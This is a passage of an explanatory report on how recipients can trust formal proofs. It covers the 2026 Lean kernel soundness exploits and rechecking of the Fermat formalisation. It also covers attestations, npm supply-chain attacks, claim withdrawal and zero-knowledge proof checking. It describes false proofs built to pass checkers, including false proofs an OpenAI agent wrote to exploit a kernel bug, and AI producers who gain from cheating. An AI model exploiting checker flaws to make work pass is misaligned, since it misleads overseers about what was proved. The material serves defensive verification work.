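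The comparison does not help if the recipient leaves a definition blank for the producer to fill in. In Reservoir's example, the producer must settle the Riemann hypothesis by replacing a blank with "true" or "false" and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A cheat could fill the blank with the hypothesis itself, making the proof trivial, so someone has to inspect what the producer puts there.

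SafeVerify, which Reservoir also lists, takes two compiled files, one with the expected statements and one with the proofs. Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (January 2026) shows why compiled files are risky. He forced a negative number into the memory that Lean uses for a natural number. Lean's kernel then accepted that this "number" was neither at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor greater than it. Anything follows from a contradiction, and Hanson used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

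The false proof passed SafeVerify and lean4checker, and its list of axioms looked normal. It failed in comparator because the export turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, 4,294,967,296, for which the proof no longer worked. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within six hours. Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, explained in the same discussion that Lean's kernel relies on data being well formed, and that a hostile compiled file can contain data that isn't. He suspected that similar tricks would work on Rocq.

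### The kernel bugs of 2026

Exporting the proof as text does not help if the kernel accepts an invalid step in it. In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found several soundness bugs, which are errors that let a checker accept a false theorem.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which covers the fix of July 22, explains that an attacker could use the bug only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, which keeps the producer's code in a separate process.

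The next bug was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof even though it was invalid.

The fault was in how the kernel handles new data types. The kernel replaces part of a complicated definition with a simpler helper type and checks the helper. Some parameters disappeared in this replacement, so the kernel never checked them, and a proof could hide a nonsensical expression in one of them. The expression survived the export to text, so the bug worked even against comparator, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned.

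The independent kernel nanoda did check the place where the expression was hidden, but the expression also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Its developers had fixed that bug only a week before somebody reported the Lean bug, so a week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the false proof, but the current version did not. In the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

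Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short example and reported it on July 28. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* gives the vulnerability a medium severity score of 6.8. The Lean Kernel Arena now has a public test based on the vulnerability, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which a kernel passes by rejecting the proof.

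A bug fixed in August is a stronger reason not to rely on two kernels alone. It concerned how a kernel recognises that an expression is a proposition, a statement that can have a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted a false proof based on this bug. A recipient who used the latest version of both before August 21 could have been deceived. The same release fixed another bug, which OpenAI's internal models had found. An OpenAI agent wrote two false proofs that exploited that bug, and nanoda rejected both.

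A third kernel might have helped, since the Lean developers believe that lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, never had the bug that led nanoda to accept an invalid proof in August. But lean4lean did have the July bug, because its author had copied the official kernel's treatment of data types. A second checker is useful only where its developers worked independently of the first's. This applies to the underlying software too. Some of the August fixes concerned Lean's memory management and the GMP arithmetic library, and these faults did not affect kernels that used neither. *Lean4Lean* (2024) had already argued that Lean needed more external checkers. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that anyone using such a checker still has to trust Lean's logic, the checker's developers and the compiler they used.

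### The "proof" that fits in a margin

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's check marks. The kernel was not at fault. Lean allows a proof to run compiled code and accept the answer, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. This is safe only if the compiled code agrees with the mathematical definition.

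Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If a user asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the correct answer was an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. The proof used both the correct answer and the compiled version's answer to conclude that an empty text was not empty, then derived Fermat's theorem from that contradiction.

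The recipient can detect the trick by listing the proof's axioms, because Lean records the use of compiled code as a fourth axiom. Comparator would reject the proof for the same reason, unless the recipient had permitted that axiom. The Lean developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch five days after the report.

The failures of 2026 compare as follows:

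| Flaw | What accepted the false proof | What did not | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed number (January) | Lean's kernel, lean4checker, SafeVerify | comparator | SafeVerify within six hours |
| Hostile code in the kernel's process (July) | Lean's kernel | comparator | Lean 4.32.1, July 22 |
| Unchecked parameter (July) | Lean's kernel, comparator without nanoda, week-old nanoda | Current nanoda | One hour after the report; Lean 4.32.2, July 28 |
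| Misjudged proposition (August) | Lean's kernel, nanoda | Probably lean4lean | Lean 4.33.1, August 21 |
| Text-cutting function (September) | Lean's ordinary check marks | List of axioms | Three hours for the memory fault, five days for the mismatch |

These were deliberate attacks or demonstrations, not accidents during ordinary proof work. For an honest proof, one up-to-date kernel and a list of axioms are usually enough. If the recipient has reason to suspect the producer, or the producer is an AI agent that gains from a successful proof, the recipient should take all seven steps and update every checker first.

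### Fermat's Last Theorem, in full

The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026 shows what a careful recheck involves. Claude's agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which divides a theorem into small statements and checks each proof separately, assuming that the statements it relies on are true. On August 17, the platform marked the final theorem as proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that one of the agents then warned its human colleagues that this was not yet a check of the whole proof. Among other things, somebody still had to confirm that no statement was used, directly or indirectly, in its own proof.

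The next morning, the team recompiled the proofs of all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later, they built everything as a single project, which would have failed if the final theorem depended on anything besides Lean's three axioms. The project also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic's own, which protects the result from weak definitions in the middle of the proof. Claude had proved only restricted versions of several famous theorems along the way, but Mathlib's statement still had to follow from them.

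The team then ran comparator, which confirmed that the theorem matched a reference file based only on Mathlib and replayed the whole proof. Nanoda, which the team had modified to run faster without changing its rules, also accepted the proof. The team published the modifications so that others could examine them. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate project to formalise the same theorem, also compiled the proof and ran the standard checking tool. His check is especially useful to other recipients because he was not part of the team that produced the proof.

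A recipient who cannot read 13 million lines of proof can still afford to recheck them. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory. That is about 560 hours of work for one core, far too much for a laptop, but a company could rent a suitable machine for tens of dollars. Producing the proof cost far more. Anthropic reports that its agents generated about six billion tokens (pieces of text).

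### Certificates from solvers

Many proofs about programs come from automatic solvers instead of a proof language. A SAT solver decides whether a formula made of true-or-false variables has a solution. An SMT solver also handles numbers, arrays and other data. To check `fits`, an engineer can use an SMT solver to search for an n above 60 that the 32-bit version accepts. The solver would find one, such as 4,294,967,292, which anybody can confirm by running the function.

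If the engineer corrects `fits`, the answer becomes no, and there is no example to run. The recipient then needs a certificate that no solution exists. Take these three conditions:

```
1.  a or b
2.  (not a) or b
3.  not b
```

A certificate could consist of two steps. First, lines 1 and 2 imply that b is true, because b must hold whether a is true or false. Second, this contradicts line 3. As with the certificates for neural networks, the checker only has to confirm the steps.

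SAT certificates are fairly portable because most solvers can write them in a common format called DRAT. A related format, LRAT, also lists the earlier lines that each step uses, which makes checking faster. Some checkers for these certificates are formally verified, and the proof for one of them, cake_lpr, extends to its machine code. SMT solvers use many more kinds of reasoning and have no single common format. A producer who sends an SMT certificate should therefore name the format and a checker that reads it.

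Certificates can also be very large. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a SAT solver to show that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives the same colour to some a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Their certificate took up almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can reconstruct it, but doing so requires repeating much of the computation.

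Using a certificate inside a proof language can make the result harder to recheck. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic sends questions about fixed-width numbers to a SAT solver and, to save time, checks the solver's certificate with compiled code. The Lean Language Reference describes honest uses of this tactic as generally trustworthy. However, the compiled code adds an axiom, and comparator and other external checkers cannot confirm the result. A supplier should avoid this shortcut if it knows its customer will use these checkers.

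### Moving a proof to another tool

The device company might want to combine a supplier's theorem in Rocq with its own proof in Lean. It cannot load the Rocq files directly into Lean, because the two languages use different logics and proof formats.

OpenTheory is a common format for HOL4, HOL Light and ProofPower, three proof systems with almost the same logic. A program can translate their proofs step by step. Dedukti, a checker developed mainly at the French research institute Inria, connects systems that differ more. Users describe each system's logic as a set of rules, and Dedukti can then check proofs from that system. In 2018, François Thiré used it to translate a library of arithmetic from Matita into several other systems. Such a translation succeeds only if the target system supports every kind of reasoning that the proof uses.

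Even a successful translation can change what a reader takes the theorem to mean. Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, whereas the proof system PVS rejects the expression. A translated theorem may also refer to its own copy of the natural numbers, which somebody has to connect to the target system's numbers before anyone can use the theorem there.

AI systems can also rewrite the proof in the new language, as coding agents did when they ported CompCert from Rocq to Lean. The new proof does not depend on the old one, so the recipient can check it in the usual way. But the agents may have changed the theorem or its definitions, so somebody has to compare these with the originals.

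### Why old proofs stop compiling

A proof can become hard to recheck even if it stays where it was written. Its source files contain instructions to tactics, such as "simplify this expression using the library". If the library's authors rename a lemma or improve a tactic, the same instruction may produce a different result and the rest of the proof may fail. Lean then can't rebuild the proof from the source, even though the theorem is still true.

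Moving Anthropic's Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files (26%). Of these, 5,672 needed individual repairs, even though almost a third of the project's text consists of generated settings that keep the library's behaviour stable. Security fixes can also make Lean reject a proof. Since version 4.33.1, for example, its kernel has rejected numbers that take up more than 128 MB, unless the user raises the limit.

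Hospitals may use the sepsis monitor for ten years, by which time the supplier's proof may compile only with an old version of Lean whose kernel has known soundness bugs. The device company can build the proof with the old version in a sandbox, export it as text and check the text with current kernels. The exported text contains the finished steps of the proof instead of instructions to tactics, so changes to the library do not affect it. The export format sometimes changes, so the company should store the exporter and a compatible checker with the proof.

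## Signing, recording and withdrawing claims

Few recipients will recheck a proof when that takes 96 processor cores six hours, and some cannot, because the producer keeps the proof secret. They rely instead on an attestation, which is a statement about a named artefact, signed by whoever vouches for it. In the running example, an auditor rechecks the proof about the supplier's message library and signs an attestation for the device company. The company needs to know exactly what the auditor checked and needs a way to find out if the check is later found to be unsound.

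### An attestation for the message library

A common format comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for claims about how people produce software. Its *Statement layer specification* defines the central part, the statement. A statement has a subject (one or more files, each with its hash), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the content of the claim). An envelope around the statement holds the signature, which identifies the signer.

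The auditor's statement might look like this. It is slightly simplified, because real statements use web addresses to identify types.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "libmonitor-2.1-arm64.so",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9f3c..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "formal-proof-check v1",
  "predicate": {
    "theorem": "parse_memory_safe",
    "inWords": "For all input bytes, the library reads and
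                writes only its own block of memory",
    "specification": { "sha256": "41b7..." },
    "processorModel": { "sha256": "e05a..." },
    "exportedProof": { "sha256": "c802..." },
    "axioms": ["propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"],
    "checkers": [
      { "name": "Lean kernel", "version": "4.32.2" },
      { "name": "nanoda", "sha256": "77de..." }
    ],
    "result": "accepted by both",
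    "checkedOn": "2026-08-03",
    "recheckBy": "2027-02-03"
  }
}
```

The signature covers the whole statement, so nobody can attach the result to another file or change the name of a checker without invalidating the signature. The hashes let the device company confirm the build and the specification, and find the same proof again in ten years. The three axioms are Lean's standard ones.

in-toto's official Go library rejects a statement that lacks a subject, a hash, a predicate type or a predicate. It does not judge the content, so an auditor who forgot to list the axioms would still produce a well-formed attestation.

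### What the signature adds

A valid signature shows that someone with the auditor's key signed the file's exact bytes. It doesn't reliably show when they signed, because a signer can type any date into the file. An outside service has to record the signature or add its own timestamp to establish when the signature existed.

The attestation makes the auditor accountable for a precise claim that anyone with the proof can test. The signed statement can still be false, because an auditor could sign it without running the checkers.

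The device company must also decide whose signature to accept for each claim. SLSA's *Verification summary*, part of an industry specification for software supply chains, requires recipients to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier. The company should therefore reject a "proof checked by the auditor" attestation signed by the supplier.

### Recording how somebody built the file

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) deals mainly with provenance, the record of where a file came from and how somebody built it. Version 1.2 has a separate track for the handling of source code, but the build levels are the best known:

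| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Catches mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version; easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the build's own code | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

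These levels do not cover what the program does. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality and malicious producers. A product's level also does not depend on the levels of its components, so a level 3 monitor could contain a library with no provenance.

A verification summary is an attestation that lets a recipient rely on someone else's examination of the evidence. A verifier checks a file and its attestations against a written policy, then signs a statement giving the result ("PASSED" or "FAILED"), the time and the policy's location. The recipient does not have to see the underlying records, so a supplier can keep its build process confidential.

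An auditor could use this format for a proof today. The policy would name the theorem, the permitted axioms and the checkers. The levels field accepts custom values that do not begin with `SLSA_`. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes a precedent in which the company's Macaron tool reports the result of a custom policy and leaves the levels empty.

The summary has no expiry field. The auditor may add one, but software that does not recognise the field must ignore it, so a recipient's older tool would go on accepting the summary after it had expired. A new predicate type with a compulsory expiry date would be safer, because a tool that did not recognise the type could not treat the attestation as an ordinary pass.

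### Short-lived keys and public logs

An auditor who signs everything with one key has to protect it for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by tying each signature to an online identity:

1. The signer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. An automated build can use an identity that its build service issues.
2. The signing tool creates a new key, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to the identity for about ten minutes.
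3. The tool signs the file and discards the secret key.
4. A public log records the signature, and a trusted timestamp shows that the signer made it while the certificate was valid.

The recipient checks the signer's identity as well as the signature. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command that verifies an AI model requires both the expected signer and the identity provider. Without that check, anyone with a Google account could produce a signature that passes verification.

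The auditor can also use the log to notice signatures that it did not make. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, extended this idea to all supply-chain statements in its SCITT project (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). It published the design in June 2026 as *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues. A log operator checks the signature on a statement, adds the statement to a list that nobody can delete from, and returns a signed receipt.

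A receipt can be short even if the log is long. Suppose a log holds eight statements. The operator hashes each one, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash remains. To confirm that the eighth statement is in the log, a recipient needs only three other hashes: the hash of the seventh statement, the combined hash of the fifth and sixth, and the combined hash of the first four. Combining them in order with the eighth statement's hash should give the final hash that the operator signed. For a log of a million statements, the receipt needs about 20 hashes. If the operator altered an old entry, the final hash would change, and anyone who had kept the earlier hash could detect it.

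The supplier can register a hash in place of a sensitive statement, though the log may still reveal when the supplier released each product. A receipt does not show that a statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". An issuer can also leave statements out, so a log with one successful proof check may omit ten failed ones.

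### Bills of materials and signed AI models

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, usually in SPDX or CycloneDX format. In *Engineering Trustable AI*, Richards quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying "we know more about what is in our sausages than our software". An AI bill of materials adds the AI models and the data behind them.

Richards presents TAIBOM, a British project that attaches signed claims to the components of an AI system. The claims can cover who made a component, how they made it, how well it performed in tests and what its licence permits. An author, an auditor or an AI agent can make these claims, so a reader who sees that a component "has an attestation" still has to find out what kind it is and who made the claim.

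The device company can sign the sepsis network's weights and supporting files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list of file hashes that can include the weights, tokenizer, configuration and data sets. If somebody fine-tunes the network or replaces the tokenizer, verification fails. The list does not cover the processor or a system prompt that an operator adds later.

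These formats overlap less than their number suggests. ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, points out that model signatures, build provenance and bills of materials can all be in-toto statements with different predicates. A proof check could be one more, although none of the formats has a standard type for it:

| Format | Can it hold a proof check now? | What it would need |
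|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Yes, as a custom type | A type that producers and recipients agree on |
| SLSA build provenance | No, it describes the build | A separate attestation for the proof |
| SLSA verification summary | Partly, as a pass or fail against a policy | Fields for the theorem, checkers, axioms and expiry |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Partly, as a linked document; CycloneDX also has general fields for claims and evidence | Standard fields for proofs |
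| OpenSSF Model Signing | Only as another file in the signed list | Support for annotations, which its designers planned at the launch in 2025 |
| SCITT | Yes, it accepts any content | An agreed format for that content |

An agreed in-toto type would be the most useful addition, since SCITT could log it without any change. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, proposes tamper-proof records of AI model metadata, and these records could refer to the same type. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* shows that the standard interface to SCITT logs was still awaiting publication in mid-2026, so a company that adopts SCITT now may have to adapt its software later.

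### Malicious code from trusted sources

On March 31, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. According to the Axios maintainer's account, quoted in Openwall (2026), the attacker deceived him with a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, got malware onto his computer, and used it to take his npm login. For about three hours, anyone who installed Axios without specifying a version received the malicious one.

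The registry's records contained warning signs. Datadog Security Labs found that GitHub Actions, an automated build service, had published version 1.14.0, whereas a user had published 1.14.1 directly. VentureBeat reports that the genuine release had provenance and a link to its source code, and that the malicious one had neither. Npm did not require either, and customers had to choose to check for them. Checking for attestations protects a recipient from a release without one only if the recipient's software treats a missing attestation as a failure.

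Adventures in Nodeland, a blog about JavaScript, objected that provenance would not have stopped an attacker who controlled the maintainer's computer, because the attacker could have made an official release in the maintainer's name. Six weeks after the Axios attack, users of other projects found that valid provenance was not enough.

On May 11, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of tools for building websites. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls it the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) and GitLab's advisory, the attackers combined three weaknesses. An unsafe setting let code from an outsider's copy of the project run with too much access. That code planted files in a cache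 used by the official release process. When the release process loaded those files, they read its memory and stole the token that identified it to npm.

The attackers then published under TanStack's real identity. The provenance correctly named the official release process but did not show that TanStack's developers had written the code. SLSA level 3 forbids one build from poisoning another's cache, so a valid provenance record is also weaker evidence than an assessment of the service that issued it.

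The build log could have exposed the release. According to a timeline from Strobes, a security company, the tests failed and the official process skipped its publishing step, yet the packages appeared on npm while the process was still running. A recipient who required a successful build as well as valid provenance would have rejected them. Short-lived credentials did not help much because the attackers needed only six and a half minutes.

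GitHub, which owns npm, changed npm and GitHub Actions over the following months (Ose and Steindler, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, 2026). In September, however, Mascellino reported in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) that another compromised package had carried valid provenance.

The same attack on the supplier could produce a malicious library with a signed but false attestation that its proof had passed. This is a good reason for the auditor to run the checkers on separate machines with separate keys. The auditor's attestation would not cover the malicious library's new hash, so the device company would catch the substitution if it refused any build the auditor had not attested.

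### Withdrawing a claim

Nobody can withdraw a signature, so the auditor's attestation will still verify after somebody refutes the claim. A SCITT receipt also remains valid, because recipients can check it without contacting the log. Birkholz and colleagues tell an issuer that learns of a change to register a new statement about the same subject. The device company must therefore check the log for the latest statement instead of relying on the copy in its files. Otherwise, a supplier could hand over last year's approval without mentioning this year's withdrawal.

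The scope of a withdrawal should depend on what went wrong. For example, a tester might find a message that makes the library write outside its memory. If the test broke one of the theorem's assumptions, perhaps by using a different processor, the theorem may still be true, but the auditor should state that assumption more clearly. If the test met every assumption, then the model, the proof check or the binding is wrong, and the auditor should withdraw the claim. The supplier has to fix the library in both cases.

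A stolen key casts doubt on signatures but not on the theorems they cover. If a thief copies the auditor's key on September 1 and the auditor discovers this on September 10, an attestation that a trusted log recorded on August 3 is still good evidence, because the thief did not yet have the key. An attestation that merely contains the date August 3 could be a forgery. The auditor has to confirm which of the entries logged between September 1 and 10 it made. SCITT leaves the method of revoking stolen keys to its users.

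Immediate revocation can also do harm. The malicious Axios release ran inside the process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the attacker had probably not obtained the signing certificate, but treated it as compromised. It first worked with Apple to block notarization, Apple's approval of new Mac software, for anything signed with the old certificate. Full revocation might have stopped genuine apps from opening for the first time, so OpenAI delayed it until May 8 to give users time to update.

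Five days after that deadline, OpenAI had to announce another replacement of its signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware had reached two employees' devices and code repositories that contained signing certificates. The company was already introducing a rule to delay installing newly published packages, but those two devices did not have it yet. This time it set the revocation for June 12.

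The device company could use the same two stages. It would immediately reject new software signed with the stolen key, but let monitors already in hospitals keep running while it checked and re-signed their software. A monitor that failed to start because of a revoked certificate could be more dangerous than the theft.

### When the checker was unsound

The auditor's example attestation is dated August 3, 2026, and lists Lean 4.32.2 and nanoda. On August 21, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that had allowed both checkers to accept a false theorem. The device company should then take these steps:

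1. Find every attestation that depends on the affected versions. A bill of materials will not usually help, because the checker is not part of the monitor, so the company needs a searchable index of its attestations. Verification summaries may omit the evidence behind them, in which case the company has to ask the verifier.
2. Mark the claim as unconfirmed. The bug does not show that the theorem is false, and the library is the same as it was the day before.
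3. Decide what to do in the meantime. The known false proofs were deliberate constructions, so an accident is unlikely. If the company trusts the supplier and has other evidence, such as extensive tests, it can reasonably keep the monitors in use. It should be more cautious if an AI agent wrote the proof without supervision.
4. Have the auditor recheck the stored proof with corrected versions of both checkers, and preferably with a third that does not share the fault. The auditor should first confirm that the hashes of the proof and specification match the attestation.
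5. If the checkers accept the proof, obtain a new attestation that names the corrected versions and replaces the old one. If a checker rejects it, find out why. The new version of Lean also limits the size of numbers, so a rejection may only require a different setting. If the proof relied on the bug, the company has no proof, and it should re-examine everything else from the same producer.
6. Tell everyone who received a claim based on the old attestation, including the regulator, and send them the result.

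The recheck should take hours or days, because nobody has to write a new proof unless the old one fails. The recheck is possible only if somebody kept the exported proof. If the attestation recorded "formally verified: passed" but not the checker versions, the company could not take even the first step.

### Expiry dates and triggers for a recheck

The evidence for a theorem can weaken over time, even though the theorem's truth does not change. People find bugs in proof checkers, and processor makers publish errors in their chips that may contradict the model used in the proof. SCITT does not specify how organisations notify one another of such changes, so the auditor may withdraw an attestation without the device company hearing of it.

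An expiry date limits how long that can go unnoticed. With the six-month limit in the example, the company would have to ask for a new check by February 2027 even if it had missed the announcement in August. A shorter period would catch problems sooner but cost more. Six months seems reasonable for a proof that a rented machine can recheck in a day, given how many checker bugs people found in 2026.

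A soundness bug in a listed checker, a counterexample, a stolen key or a correction to the processor model should prompt an early recheck. The contract should name the person who watches for these events and set a deadline for telling customers.

When an attestation expires, the monitor should keep running and the company's engineers should receive an alert. The company can then renew the claim or tell the regulator that it no longer relies on the claim.

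## Proving a claim in zero knowledge

To rely on an attestation, the device company has to trust the auditor, and the supplier has to show the auditor its source code. A zero-knowledge proof that a checker accepted the supplier's formal proof could make both unnecessary.

The formal proof has to stay secret along with the code, because it states facts that hold each time a loop starts, such as "the buffer holds at most 12 unread measurements". *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh) warns that such statements can reveal a program's design. The reasoning can be valuable even when the program is public. *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) points out that companies that analyse other people's code may not want to reveal their methods. Zero-knowledge proofs could also be used in certification. *ZKSMT* (Luick, Kolesar and colleagues) gives the example of the US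 government's FIPS 140-2 standard, under which vendors of cryptographic software had to let auditors inspect it.

### What the proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof has a prover, here the supplier, and a verifier, here the device company. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, give the three properties it must have:

- Completeness: an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement.
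- Soundness: no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false statement.
- Zero knowledge: the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

Cryptographers define the last property precisely by requiring that a program without the secret could produce a convincing imitation of the whole exchange. If it can, the real exchange contains nothing that depends on the secret. Practical systems weaken soundness slightly by allowing a tiny chance of error and, in most cases, by assuming that the prover has limited computing power.

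For some statements, the proof must show that the prover knows a suitable secret, not only that one exists. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with SHA-256, a hash function with 256-bit outputs. There are twice as many 257-bit inputs as possible outputs, so two of those inputs must have the same hash. Anyone can prove that such a pair exists, but this does not show that they have found one.

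The supplier also needs a commitment, a short value computed from a file and a random number. The commitment reveals nothing about the file, and the supplier cannot later pass it off as a commitment to a different file. The random number is needed because anyone who guessed the file's contents could check the guess against an ordinary hash.

### Proving the right program

The supplier can now state what it wants to prove:

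```
public:   theorem T, commitment C
secret:   program P, formal proof F, random number r
prove:    commit(P, r) = C
          the checker accepts F as a proof that P satisfies T
```

The secret items together form the witness. The supplier has to show that it knows them, because many files can share the same commitment. A harmless program that matches C may well exist even if the supplier's own program is faulty.

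Suppose the supplier commits to a parser that rejects every message. Such a parser is easy to prove memory-safe, so the supplier can produce a valid zero-knowledge proof about it and then ship a different library that contains a buffer overflow. The device company's check still succeeds because nothing ties C to the file in the monitor.

The company should therefore insist on a proof about the file it received. Since it already has that file, P need not be secret. The theorem can contain the file's bytes or its hash, and only the source code and the formal proof stay hidden. This works directly if the formal proof is about machine code, as with the libsignal harness. If it is about source code, the supplier must also prove that the secret source and the shipped file behave the same way. Luick and colleagues planned this step for a complete system but did not build it. Luo and colleagues left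 out a related step, proving that the formula they check describes the secret program.

If the program runs only on the supplier's servers, the company has no file to compare with C. It would need a remote attestation that the servers are running the committed program.

### Proofs from automatic solvers

Luo and colleagues built ZKUNSAT for certificates from SAT solvers. An engineer turns a program and a possible error into a formula that has a solution only if the error can happen. The certificate shows that the formula has no solution, using steps called resolutions, each of which derives a condition from two others.

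ZKUNSAT turns these steps into algebra. It gives each variable, and each negated variable, its own number and represents a condition as a product. If a is 2, b is 3 and "not a" is 5, the step that derives "b" from "a or b" and "(not a) or b" looks like this:

```
a or b           (X - 2)(X - 3)
(not a) or b     (X - 5)(X - 3)
b                (X - 3)
```

The conclusion multiplied by (X − 2) must equal the first condition, and multiplied by (X − 5) it must equal the second. In longer steps the prover may also have to supply a missing factor. To check the first equation, the verifier picks a random X after the prover has committed to the conditions. With X = 10, both sides are 56. If the prover had falsely derived a condition "c" whose number is 7, the conclusion would be (X − 7) and the two sides would be 24 and 56. Two different products can agree at only a few values of X, and in ZKUNSAT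 the verifier picks from 2^128 values, so cheating almost always fails. The verifier learns only whether the two sides match, not what they equal.

ZKUNSAT verified the safety of two Linux drivers and two Windows drivers in under five minutes each. These results cover only runs in which each loop repeats up to a set number of times. Programs with floating-point arithmetic took up to three hours, and a certificate of 600,000 steps exhausted the machine's 64 GB of memory. The verifier learns the number of steps in the certificate and the length of its longest condition. The two parties must exchange messages throughout the proof, so the supplier would have to repeat it for each customer.

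Luick and colleagues extended the approach to SMT solvers. One of their examples is a function that searches an array and overwrites the item it finds. The search returns either −1 or a valid position, and the function writes only if the result is at least 0. An unsafe write would need a result that is at least 0 but not a valid position, which contradicts the description of the search.

SMT certificates use dozens of rules. Hiding which rule each step uses would normally mean running every rule at every step. ZKSMT instead groups the steps by rule and runs only the rule each group needs. The verifier learns how often each rule occurs, but not the order in which the rules are used.

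Luick and colleagues tested ZKSMT on formulas from Boogie, a program-verification tool. Most took a few seconds, and the largest took 39 seconds. A certificate of 200,000 steps from another collection took about three hours. On the shortest Boogie certificate, which had six steps, ZKSMT took two seconds, while an ordinary checker run in a general-purpose zkVM took 1 hour and 51 minutes.

### Lean proofs and zkPi

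Solver certificates are less suitable for theorems about inputs of every size. ZKUNSAT can prove that 11 pigeons cannot fit into 10 holes without sharing, but it needs a new, much longer certificate for each larger number of pigeons. Laufer and colleagues' zkPi works with Lean proofs, and proved a version of the pigeonhole principle for all numbers in just under four minutes.

In Lean every expression has a type, and the type of a proof is the theorem it proves. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type. Take two functions, f and g, which each turn a natural number into a natural number, and a natural number a. The claim is that f (g a) is also a natural number. These five lines establish it:

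```
1. a is a number                      (given)
2. g turns a number into a number     (given)
3. f turns a number into a number     (given)
4. g a is a number                    (from 1 and 2)
5. f (g a) is a number                (from 3 and 4)
```

An ordinary type checker starts with only the expression f (g a). It takes the expression apart, chooses a rule for each part and repeats this on the smaller parts. Doing this in zero knowledge takes a lot of computation, because systems like zkPi first turn the work into a fixed set of equations, called a circuit, which must cover every branch the checker might take, even those it doesn't use.

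The central idea of zkPi is that the prover supplies all five lines, which logicians usually draw as a tree. The prover finds them in private, and the circuit only confirms that each line follows from the lines it cites. The circuit also checks a repeated result only once. The same method works in arithmetic. To show that 3 is not zero modulo 7 (where only remainders after division by 7 count), a prover can supply the number 5. The circuit then needs one multiplication, 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves remainder 1. If 3 were zero modulo 7, the product would leave remainder 0. Without the 5, the circuit would have to compute 3 to the sixth power, which takes more multiplications.

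Even so, each line adds about 1,600 equations to the circuit. Laufer and colleagues tried zkPi on 2,000 existing theorems, half from Lean's standard library and half from Mathlib, using a machine with eight cores and 64 GB of memory. zkPi proved 57.9% of the standard-library theorems and 14.1% of the Mathlib theorems, within 4.5 minutes each. More than half of the Mathlib theorems exhausted the memory, partly because zkPi proves each theorem from first principles instead of relying on earlier ones. Another fifth used quotient types, a feature of Lean that zkPi does not support.

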